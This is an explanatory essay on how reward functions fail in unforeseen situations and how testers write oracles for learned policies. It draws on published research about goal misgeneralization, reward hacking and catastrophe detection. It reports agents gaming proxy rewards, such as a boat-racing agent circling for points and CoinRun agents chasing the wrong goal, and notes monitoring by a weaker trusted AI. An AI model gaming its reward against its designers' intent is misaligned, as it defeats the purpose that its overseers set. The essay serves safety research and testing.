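# Specifying acceptable agent behavior in situations the reward function never anticipated

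## Why does a reward function fail to settle what an agent should do in an unforeseen situation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to get as high a numerical score as it can. Researchers have used it to build game players, robot controllers and driving software, and developers use it as one stage in training large language models. The designer writes a rule for awarding the score, called the reward function, instead of specifying what the agent should do at each moment, and training finds behavior that scores well. This works tolerably while the agent faces situations like those in its training. In other situations, someone still has to say what the agent should do, and the score is a poor guide.

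A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, as its sensors and software record it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions, and the agent's *return* is the sum of those numbers over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. The *training distribution* is the situations that come up in training and how often each occurs. A state unlike any of those situations is *out of distribution*.

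Take an invented example, a robot that carries medicines and samples around a hospital. Its designers give it 100 points for each completed delivery and subtract one point for each second on the way. In training it meets closed doors, trolleys and people on their feet. One night, with 60 seconds of its route left, it finds a patient lying on the corridor floor. It has roughly four options:

| Option | Seconds to delivery | Return for the rest of the trip |
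|---|---|---|
| Drive round the patient | 65 | 35 |
| Call for help, then drive on | 85 | 15 |
| Go back and take another corridor | 150 | −50 |
| Stop until someone clears the way | 360 | −260 |

These four figures depend only on delivery time, so they would be the same if a laundry bag of the same size lay in the patient's place.

A reward function returns a number for every state it can represent, but its designer thought about only some of those states. Nothing in the output shows which ones, so a reward of 35 could be deliberate or accidental. At this hospital, the reward function puts twenty seconds ahead of a person on the floor, though nobody decided that it should, because the question never came up.

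Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, base a formal account on this gap. They treat a reward function as a means of meeting a person's expectations about which states the agent should reach or avoid. The person picks a reward that would meet those expectations if their beliefs about the agent and its environment were correct. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real environment violates at least one expectation. Specifying the expectations directly is difficult, partly because the list would be long and partly because people leave out states they believe impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Mistaken beliefs can even lead the agent to do the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one. If the person confuses the two, every reward that looks right to them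 sends the agent to the unsafe state.

At least three different things can go wrong between the intention and the number, and they call for different repairs.

### A feature the state does not contain

If the robot's software records both the patient and the laundry bag as "obstacle, 1.7 meters long", no reward function over those states can tell them apart, however carefully anyone tunes it. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) describes similar problems in driving. A camera-based lane follower whose developers never showed it snow receives images that contain the relevant information, but it has no feature for snow. A car whose sensors cannot tell lava from rock never receives the relevant information at all when it is near a volcano. Both cases are worse than a merely extreme one, such as a car that must suddenly go much faster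 than it ever did in training, where the features are right and only their combination is new.

A state may also leave out what the agent did earlier. The standard reward function is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step and not on what came before. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a small task that no such function can express, which is to always go in the same direction. Going left forever and going right forever are both acceptable, so both moves must be optimal in every state. But then a policy that switches between them is also optimal, even though it fails the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for each of three ways of defining a task, there are some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

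A designer can often fix this problem by adding the missing history to the state, such as a flag for "has already called for help", but only if they foresaw the need for the flag.

### A value nobody chose

Even if the robot has a person detector, its reward function may give "person on the floor" a score that the designer never intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects grass and dirt paths. She trains a terrain classifier on those and rewards quick travel that keeps off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, the classifier has no category for it and outputs something meaningless. The reward function still turns that output into a number, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

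A reward function assigns zero value to any feature it omits. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An agent that optimizes such an objective may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

It would be comforting to put this down to carelessness, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found it all over the published research on self-driving cars. For nine reward functions they could compute the return of two trips: one in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. They then worked out how reliable a car would have to be before driving scored as well as parking. The break-even success rate *p* solves

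G(parked) = *p* · G(arrives) + (1 − *p*) · G(crashes),

where G is the return of a trip. If arriving earns 10, crashing costs 10 and parking earns nothing, *p* is one half, and driving outscores parking for any car that arrives more often than it crashes. None of the nine functions required driving more safely than a drunk American of 16 or 17. The strictest put the break-even point at about 2,000 times that teenager's estimated crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

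Presumably no researcher wanted this. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained agent drove satisfactorily. That procedure fits the reward to the situations in the trials, so whether it suits other situations is a matter of luck.

Using a game's existing score as the reward is no safer. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, on the assumption that the points would track finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three reappearing targets. It repeatedly caught fire and rammed other boats, yet averaged 20 percent more points than human players.

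### Several rewards that fit the same training

Two reward functions that differ only in whether they penalize lava produce the same behavior on grass and dirt, so watching a robot there cannot reveal which one its designer would have wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the *proxy reward*, the one the designer wrote down, is only evidence about the intended reward, and they base a method of cautious inference on this idea.

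Learning the reward from people instead of writing it by hand does not remove the ambiguity. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that a person teaching a robot cannot attend to everything at once. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot then learns little from the demonstrations about how much that distance matters, and what it does learn may be misleading. The paper proposes that the robot detect the neglected features and ask specifically about those. However, the robot works from a list of candidate features that someone supplies beforehand, so it will not ask about a patient on the floor if the list does not cover that.

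The best-known demonstration of what an agent may do with such an ambiguity is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, an arcade game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the run, and nothing else earned points. The levels varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A reward of 10 points for reaching the end would therefore have produced the same score as the actual reward on every training run.

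Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall". Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

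The CoinRun result is old and comes from small networks trained on the pixels of a cartoon game. It showed that the failure can occur even when the reward function is correct, but it doesn't measure how often current systems fail this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to illustrate the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why an agent may learn the wrong goal even when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of training levels, a policy that pursues only the wrong goal loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops once the return is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at a policy that pursues the wrong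 goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short, which exposes it to the rare cases. They prove that an ideal version of this method works, assuming the reward is right in those cases. They grant that in practice it may not be, so someone still has to specify what the right behavior is there.

### Acceptable behavior and optimal behavior

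Everyone agrees that the agent in CoinRun should have taken the coin. The experiment tests whether an agent will do what its designers want, and researchers have made progress in predicting that. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in mazes, then let each choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. A single score per object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairings that were not used to fit the scores, although training had not required such consistency. Agents also kept goals from an early stage of training after a later stage had rewarded something else.

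None of this bears on what the hospital robot *should* do beside the patient. The hospital has to decide that even if the robot is perfectly obedient, and the robot may still break an excellent rule. The rest of this discussion is about the rule.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of miniature test environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a separate, hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. The researchers can write the performance function because they built the situation and know the problem it contains. No one has written such a function for an unforeseen situation, and a complete one would have to score every possible behavior.

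A more modest demand is to specify which behaviors are *acceptable*, meaning that an overseer would allow them whether or not something better was available. One of Abel and colleagues' three definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, in place of a single optimal one. In their example of a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, "Reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still, since neither is optimal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the same criticism of much of the theory of misaligned agents, because it measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, and a shortfall can be harmless.

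Acceptability is also easier to judge. An overseer who sees the robot call the ward desk and wait can accept this without knowing the best possible response or deciding how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk to a patient. Acceptability is therefore a natural standard for a *test oracle*, the procedure or person that decides whether observed behavior is acceptable.

A set of acceptable policies can sometimes be turned back into a reward, but the reward may favor some of those policies over others. Suppose the robot passes two points where it can call for help, one beside the patient and one round the corner, and the hospital accepts a call at either or both. If the robot's state holds no record of earlier calls, no Markov reward makes exactly those three policies optimal. For calling only round the corner to be optimal, staying silent beside the patient must not reduce the total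 reward. For calling only beside the patient to be optimal, staying silent round the corner must not reduce it either. Never calling is then optimal too. Abel and colleagues also define a looser condition, which requires only that every acceptable policy earn more reward than every unacceptable one. A small bonus for each call meets this condition. The trained robot will then call at both points, which is unnecessary but acceptable to the hospital.

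The weaker demand still requires deciding where to draw the line. Marklund and colleagues count performance as detrimental when it falls below what would have happened with no agent deployed. By that measure, driving around the patient is not detrimental, because the patient would be lying there without the robot too, yet most hospitals would surely refuse to accept it. A robot that stops at every surprise and delivers nothing could also meet a standard that only forbids harm. For the corridor, a usable answer might be as short as "call the ward desk, don't touch the patient, and leave room for whoever comes". That leaves open whether to wait, drive on or go back, and the hospital might want a different answer when the robot is carrying blood for an operation.

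## What can serve as a test oracle when nobody knows the right action?

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained delivery robots. A test needs an input and a judgment of what the program did with it. Computers can generate thousands of inputs, but someone or something still has to judge the results. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this judging step a bottleneck for automatic testing.

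Their definition of a test oracle is general enough to cover a robot. A *test sequence* records a tester's actions on a system and the system's responses, such as "patient on the floor 12 meters ahead, robot slows, robot steers left, robot delivers after 65 seconds". A test oracle is a partial function *D* that maps such sequences to true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable), but may give no verdict on some of them. For example, a bumper sensor could serve as an oracle that rejects every run in which the robot hits something and gives no verdict on the rest.

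An oracle can make two errors. It can accept unacceptable behavior, which is a *missed failure*, or reject acceptable behavior, which is a *false alarm*. To define these precisely, Barr and colleagues imagine a "ground truth" oracle *G* that gives the right verdict on every sequence *a*. They then define two properties:

- *D* is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Everything it accepts is acceptable, so there are no missed failures.
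- *D* is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a). It accepts everything acceptable, so there are no false alarms.

If the hospital's oracle accepts a run only when the robot stops and calls the ward desk, it may well be sound, but it raises a false alarm when the robot calls and then takes another corridor. An oracle that accepts any run without a collision is probably complete, but it misses a robot that drives round the patient without alerting anyone. It is easy to get one property by giving up the other. For example, an oracle that rejects every run is sound but not complete.

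Barr and colleagues say that in general no oracle has both properties, and that nobody knows *G* except in trivial cases. One philosophical solution they mention is to treat correctness as a human judgment, which makes the human oracle right by definition. That works for the hospital as long as its staff agree.

The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, including those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Learned policies are often hard to test for the same reason, because people train them when they can't write down the right action for each state. But Weyuker also pointed out that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so a program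 that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong.

### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues sort the research into four groups, according to what the tester has to work with.

A *specified* oracle checks behavior against a formal statement of what the system should do. This can be as small as an assertion, a true-or-false condition that a program checks while it runs. The hospital might require the robot to stay at least half a meter from any person and to move slowly when one is near. The great advantage of general rules like this is that they apply to cases their authors never thought of, such as the patient in the corridor. But this rule would wrongly allow the robot to drive slowly around the patient.

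A *derived* oracle comes from an existing source, such as a manual, an earlier version of the system or a record of past runs. The tool Daikon, for instance, runs a program many times and lists conditions that held every time. From a hundred ordinary nights, such a tool might infer that the robot never stands still in a corridor for more than a minute. An oracle using that condition would reject a robot that waits with the patient. People aren't very good at removing bad conditions. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

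*Implicit* oracles use the general knowledge that some events are almost always faults. If the robot's software crashes or its battery runs flat between wards, a tester can call that a failure without a specification. These oracles take little effort to set up and work on nearly any program, but they too depend on context. A robot that stands still for six minutes has usually frozen, though it may be doing the right thing if it is beside a patient.

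When none of this is available, a *human* has to judge. Barr and colleagues treat this mostly as a problem of effort, and the remedies they review make tests fewer, shorter or easier to understand. In one study they cite, people judged readable text inputs faster and more accurately than jumbled characters. For the robot, this would mean showing a nurse thirty seconds of video from the corridor instead of a night's sensor log.

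Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications published between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones and 76 with implicit ones. Only 56, or 8 percent, dealt with having no automatic oracle.

### Comparing a program with another program

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can compare the program with a second one that a separate team has written for the same task. Davis and Weyuker called this second program a *pseudo-oracle*. The tester gives both programs the same input, and if the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. The second program can be slow and crude, since nobody will use it for anything else. With three or more programs, the tester can take a majority vote, though Patel and Hierons (2018) warn in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that separate teams sometimes make the same mistake.

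This works when there is one right output, but a policy can usually do its job in several ways. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two controllers that balance an upright pendulum, neither of which is incorrect. Controller A steadies it in 10 seconds on average but lets it swing up to 15 degrees too far. Controller B takes 15 seconds but never overshoots by more than 5 degrees.

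The hospital would have the same trouble. If one robot calls the ward desk and waits while another calls and turns back, the comparison raises a false alarm. It can just as easily miss a failure. Two robots trained separately on the reward function that counts only delivery time will probably both drive round the patient, so the comparison would find no difference.

### Comparing a program with itself

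*Metamorphic testing* needs only one program. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Take a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.234 offhand, but every sine function satisfies

sin(π − x) = sin(x).

So the tester runs the program on 1.234 and then on π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

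*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method with examples of this kind. One is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If it reports a route of length 34 in a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if the links work in both directions, the shortest route back must also have length 34. The shortest route from the start to any stop along the way, plus the shortest route from that stop to the end, must also total 34. Chen and colleagues put a fault into one line of such a program and showed that these follow-up tests could expose it.

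In general, a *metamorphic relation* for a program *P* has the form

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

A metamorphic relation requires that if the inputs *x* and *y* stand in relation rᵢ, their outputs stand in relation rₒ. This gives a partial oracle, which can reveal errors but can also miss them. For example, a program that returns 0.5 for every input passes the sine test. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, calls metamorphic relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

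Patel and Hierons found experiments in which metamorphic testing detected from 5 to 100 percent of the faults that researchers had planted. It is hard to predict which metamorphic relation will work well. In one study they review, researchers compared nine relations on 16 faults. The logically weakest relation had the highest detection rate for 15 of the faults, and the strongest had the lowest for 13.

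The method suits machine learning because nobody can fully specify the right answer there either. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of recognizing cats: you can hardly characterize a cat completely, but you can require that a picture of a cat still be classified as one after you rotate it.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to simulated robot arms. The software controlling the arms takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces motor commands. The paper used five relations. Three replace "pick" with "grab", add an irrelevant object, or change the brightness of the light. These changes shouldn't matter, so the arm's path should stay roughly the same. The other two add "don't" to the instruction or move the target, so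 the path should change.

Valle and colleagues applied each relation to each of 1,864 successful runs, which gave 9,320 pairs. They measured the distance between the two paths in each pair and tried three tolerances. For each follow-up run, they also ran the usual check, which tests only whether the arm reached its goal.

| Tolerance | Only the relation failed | Both failed | Only the goal check failed |
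|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 3,655 | 640 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 2,519 | 1,776 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 1,418 | 2,877 |

The goal check rejected the same 4,295 runs each time, so the differences between the rows come only from the tolerance. At 10 cm, the relations flagged 77 percent of all pairs. Many of these may be false alarms, since an arm can take a path 11 cm away from the old one and still pick up the apple neatly. Valle and colleagues treat a broken relation only as a sign of a potential fault. At 30 cm there are fewer doubtful cases, but the relations miss two thirds of the runs that failed to reach the goal.

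The relations do find faults that a goal check can't. Two experts described the faults in a sample of 192 failures. The goal check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the relations more often exposed collisions, jerky movements and roundabout paths. *MANGO* (2026) also criticizes robot tests that check only the final state, and proposes generating finer checks automatically from the instruction. In the hospital, a test that checks only whether the medicine arrived would pass a robot that ran over the patient's hand on the way.

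### Making the situation easier

To use a relation between actions, the tester has to know how the action should change. Testers of self-driving software have used rules such as "slow down by 25 percent in rain", which required someone to know the right percentage. Policies are also hard to test because some failures are unavoidable. Traffic can leave a car with no way to avoid a crash, so an oracle that counts every crash as a fault will raise false alarms.

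*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by testing a policy in a situation and in an easier version of it. A policy that copes with the original situation should also cope with the easier one. If it does worse in the easier version, some of its failures there were avoidable.

Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state *s*, and let F\*(s) be the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. The policy has a bug at *s* if F(π, s) > F\*(s). Computing F\* directly would mean finding the best possible policy, which is usually hopeless. But suppose that state *t* is a *relaxation* of *s*. This means that for any policy you might use from *s*, there is one for *t* that succeeds whenever the first would have succeeded under the same random events. The best achievable failure rate from *t* can then be no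 higher than from *s*. So if the tester observes that π fails more often from *t* than from *s*,

F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s) ≤ F(π, s) < F(π, t),

and π must have a bug at *t*. The tester never needs to know F\* or the right action.

One of their test environments is a two-lane highway on which the policy drives a car past slower and faster traffic. The other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, though cars may enter or leave at random. With invented crash counts, a test would go like this:

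1. Start from a state *s* with two slow cars ahead in the policy's lane. Run the policy 50 times. It crashes 5 times, so F(π, s) is about 0.10.
2. Remove the nearer car to get state *t*. Any driving that avoided a crash in *s* would also avoid one in *t*, because the remaining cars behave as before. The best possible crash rate in *t* is therefore at most about 0.10.
3. Run the policy 50 times from *t*. This time it crashes 20 times, so F(π, t) is about 0.40.
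4. The policy's crash rate in *t* is at least 0.30 higher than it needs to be.

Perhaps the policy had learned to follow the nearer car and speeds up too much without it. The oracle doesn't depend on this explanation, but it does depend on the estimates. Eniser and colleagues used only 50 runs in their experiments, so a small difference could be luck, and they left a proper statistical treatment for later.

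They also tried a quicker version, which fixes the random events and compares one run from each state. If the run from *s* succeeds and the run from *t* crashes, that counts as a bug. This can mislead, because the decision that caused the crash in this particular traffic might be the best one on average.

The experiments tested well-trained policies in three simulated games, eight times each, with up to 24 hours per run. In the highway game, a perfect oracle could also be computed for comparison. The full method found 553 buggy states on average, 94 percent of the 589 found by the perfect oracle. The quick version found 71 of 80. A cruder rule, that the policy shouldn't change its action when the situation gets easier, found only 40.

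The second game was LunarLander, where the policy must land a spacecraft on its legs. Lowering the ground makes landing easier by giving the policy more time. At least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so treating every crash as a bug would have produced false alarms at least half the time. The full method confirmed 98 percent of the bugs that the quick version found. In the third game, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and the relaxation smooths the terrain. The quick version found about 13 bugs in this game.

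These results are impressive for such a simple method, but "bug" here means an avoidable crash, and somebody had to specify beforehand that crashing was the failure. In the hospital, defining failure is most of the problem. If failure means hitting a person, the method will find no bug in a robot that drives around the patient. If failure means leaving the patient without calling for help, the robot's state again needs a flag recording whether it has already called, because the method only handles failures that show in a single state.

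What makes a situation easier depends on how failure is defined. Suppose a nurse is already kneeling beside the patient. Removing the nurse gives the robot more room, so it is a relaxation if failure means only a collision. But if failure means that the patient doesn't get help, removing the nurse makes the robot's job harder.

### Testing the software that does the training

Zhang and colleagues test the software that trains the policies rather than the policies themselves, because a mistake in that code can produce poor policies without raising an error message. They invent practice problems for which they know in advance that a good controller exists.

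The problems come from control theory. The system's state is a list of numbers X, which changes at each step according to X(t+1) = AX(t) + BU(t), where U is the controller's action and A and B are fixed matrices. The aim is to bring X to zero. Suppose X is a single number and X(t+1) = 1.2X(t) + U(t). Without control, X grows by 20 percent at each step. With the controller U(t) = −0.7X(t), X halves at each step, going from 4 to 2 to 1.

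A theorem from *Lyapunov stability theory* guarantees that a stable linear system like this one has a quantity V(X) = XᵀPX, for some matrix P, that falls at every step. In the small example, X² works, falling from 16 to 4 to 1.

The oracle uses the theorem in reverse. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 random systems that some linear controller can stabilize. The software being tested trains a controller for each system, using a reward that rises as V falls and X approaches zero. They then run each controller for one step from each of 800 random states. A controller passes if V falls in a large enough share of these runs, and the software passes if enough of its controllers do.

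The evaluation covered 112 versions, half of them with bugs, of three standard training algorithms. For comparison, three people with computer science training judged recordings of the trained policies performing two classic control tasks.

| Oracle | Bugs caught (of 56) | False alarms (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| V must fall from all 800 states, for 75% of controllers | 45 | 15 |
| V must fall from 95% of states, for 75% of controllers | 34 | 0 |
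| Human panel | 38 | 38 |

The panel did exactly as well as random guessing that labels a version buggy two-thirds of the time. The difficult setup makes this weaker evidence against human judges. The panel spent about six hours on 672 recordings, roughly half a minute each, and a version counted as buggy if even one of its six recordings looked abnormal.

The automatic oracle's false-alarm rate is based on only three independent cases, because the 56 supposedly bug-free versions are three programs plus copies with harmless instructions added. All 15 false alarms in the strict setting came from one algorithm, TD3, for which the oracle rejected every version, with or without a bug. The more lenient setting avoids this, but Zhang and colleagues compared 15 settings on the same programs and say that choosing the best one in advance is an open problem.

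### Behavior that is consistently unacceptable

The hospital robot's training software could get a perfect score on this test and still produce a robot that drives around the patient, because a correct learning algorithm does not fix a flawed reward.

Relations between runs can miss the same fault. The robot drives around a patient just as it would a laundry bag, and it does the same when the light is dimmer or the corridor is wider, so it passes tests that check for consistency. To catch the fault, a tester has to add a metamorphic relation that this robot would fail, one requiring its behavior to change when a person takes the place of the bag.

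But to write this relation, the tester must already have thought of a person on the floor and decided that a person matters in a way that laundry doesn't. The relation requires only some change in behavior, so a robot that speeds up when it sees a patient would satisfy it. To rule that out, the tester has to say, at least roughly, what the robot should do instead and write a test for that.

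## How have testers written down reasonable behavior case by case?

Programmers check small pieces of software with *unit tests*, each of which sets up one situation, runs the code and compares the result with one the programmer wrote down beforehand. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, did the same for agents that work alongside people.

Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by its average reward, which barely changes if the agent fails in one situation in a thousand. With enough users, that situation will come up. Knott and colleagues first tried pairing their agents with real people, but their play varied so much from person to person that a useful comparison would have taken a huge number of games.

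### Unit tests for a cooking game

The testers worked with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the simplified research version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. They earn 20 points for each soup they serve and none for anything else. The designers of that reward didn't have to think about a partner who wanders off or a counter littered with plates.

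Knott and colleagues looked for such edge cases in the state of the kitchen and in the partner's behavior. They sorted their tests into three categories:

- **State robustness.** The right response is much the same whoever the partner is. In one test the partner already holds a plate, and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot. It passes if it does so.
- **Agent robustness.** The right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from what is in front of it. For example, a stubborn partner with soup in hand keeps trying to get past, so the agent should move out of the way.
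- **Agent robustness with memory.** The agent has to remember what the partner has been doing. If the partner has stood still for some time because the player has left the keyboard, the agent should deliver the soup itself.

The testers began with loose descriptions, such as "the partner has only just learned the game". They turned each one into one or two exact positions in which the right move would be obvious to a person with time to think. Each test consisted of a position, the expected response and a time limit. The testers also watched trained agents play and joined in, deliberately behaving oddly to find more weaknesses.

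Each test had several variants, with the players and objects in slightly different places. Ordinary code rarely needs such variants, but a learned agent may handle a spare plate on one counter and fail when the plate is on the next. The final suite had ten kinds of test, and an agent's score was the proportion it passed over 50 runs.

To check that the tests measured reasonable behavior, Knott and colleagues ran them on a planning agent they designed by hand. The agent lists the jobs that need doing, picks one and works out a path. They also tested a version of the planner tuned to play like a person, and neural networks trained to imitate human players.

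| Agent | State | Agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, at its most capable | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, tuned to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Imitation networks | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The planner's high scores are encouraging, but the same team designed the planner and the tests, so both may reflect the same idea of good cooking. The planner also keeps no record of the past, except that it moves at random when it has been stuck for a while. It still passed 75 percent of the memory tests, so many of them probably don't need memory.

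None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. They were small networks from 2021, so the figure is no guide to current agents. A more lasting finding is that the training method with the highest average reward may not score highest on the tests.

In one comparison, Knott and colleagues started the training games from positions that had come up in games between two people. Test scores rose for nearly every category and type of training partner. Average reward, measured with 20 partners the agents hadn't trained with, stayed level or fell. A developer who looked only at reward would have thrown this improvement away. Training with a mixture of partners had a different effect: it raised average reward considerably while test scores stayed about the same. (The reward gain came almost entirely from one of the four kitchens.)

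### When several responses are reasonable

Knott and colleagues discarded a situation if they couldn't find a version of it with one clear right response. They say that this was relatively rare and that the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents of the time. But those tests cover only cases on which people already agree, and people often disagree about unforeseen situations. They would have discarded the case of the patient in the hospital corridor, since the robot could reasonably either wait or go back after calling the ward desk.

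Knott and colleagues suggest that a tester could list a few reasonable behaviors and pass the agent if it does any of them. In their example, a version of the onion test where the partner's hands are empty, the agent can sensibly fetch either an onion or a plate, depending on how the partner likes to play. They left this approach for future work.

The repair is sensible, but it requires much more of the tester than an ordinary unit test does. Suppose the hospital's list has two entries, "call the ward desk and wait" and "call the ward desk and take another corridor". A robot that gets the attention of a passing nurse does neither, so it fails, though nobody at the hospital would object. The tester can add a third entry, but entries this narrow will keep producing false alarms because other acceptable behaviors will still be missing. A broader entry such as "get help" covers all of them, but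 the tester must then decide whether beeping loudly beside the patient counts, and broad entries can let real failures pass.

The tester also has to say when a behavior is complete. A cook that sets off for the onion, turns back for the plate and then switches again has started both reasonable behaviors without finishing either. The list of reasonable behaviors can also change during the test, since fetching the plate is the only one left once the partner picks up the last onion needed.

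### Judging only what is unacceptable

It may be easier to describe unacceptable behavior. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) proposed keeping an ordinary reward for everyday performance and adding a separate *predicate*, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the agent did something so bad that it must never happen.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two conditions that Christiano sets for a useful notion of "acceptable". First, an agent that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough for its overseers. Second, requiring the agent to always behave acceptably shouldn't make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does achieving nothing of interest.

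A separate predicate helps because a rare disaster may barely change the average reward. The hospital robot loses one point per second of delay. Suppose its designers also deduct 1,000 points for running over a patient. If a risky route leads to this once in 10,000 trips, the average penalty is 0.1 points per trip, so the robot would take that route to save 0.2 seconds. The designers could raise the penalty, but they would have to know by how much. With a predicate, they only have to recognize that running over a patient is unacceptable.

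The argument gets stronger as agents become more powerful. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system could probably cause an irreversible catastrophe in a few actions. Such a system has to get things right every time, or almost every time.

Christiano's judge is an oracle, for instance a quality-assurance analyst, who reads a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect it to handle them. The agent can't consult the oracle once it is at work, because there is no time. But the oracle can judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world:

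1. A second program, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke the agent into a catastrophe.
2. If the oracle marks the transcript as catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. The count of attempts goes back to zero.
3. If not, the adversary trains on the transcript with a reward of −1 and tries again.
4. After a set number of failed attempts in a row, the agent moves on to a real task.

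Knott and colleagues rejected adversaries for Overcooked because one could stand in front of the serving counter and keep the agent from ever earning a reward. Christiano's adversary would gain nothing by blocking the counter, since the agent would have made no bad decision. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if the oracle looked only at outcomes, an environment that can do anything could produce a disaster whatever the agent did, so no agent could pass.

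Finding the failures is itself a serious problem because the adversary can't try every possible environment, and Christiano doubts that this kind of training can work on its own. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes an early trial with a very simple predicate, "avoid injuries". A classifier filtered a language model's proposed text, while people used a special software tool to search for failures that the filter let through. The researchers were able to make the filter very conservative, but "avoid injuries" would still pass the robot that drives around the patient.

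Stating a better predicate is hard even for extreme cases. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophe almost as he does, as behavior that must never occur in the real world, but it classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic. Christiano's car was also speeding, so the two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, but a tester would need to know where the line falls between them.

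According to the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe detector must have a reasonable chance of catching everything we would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful agent that almost never sets it off. The center says it doesn't yet know how to build one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action that a stronger one proposes. The weaker system could take more time, question the stronger one, run experiments and flag whatever it doesn't understand.

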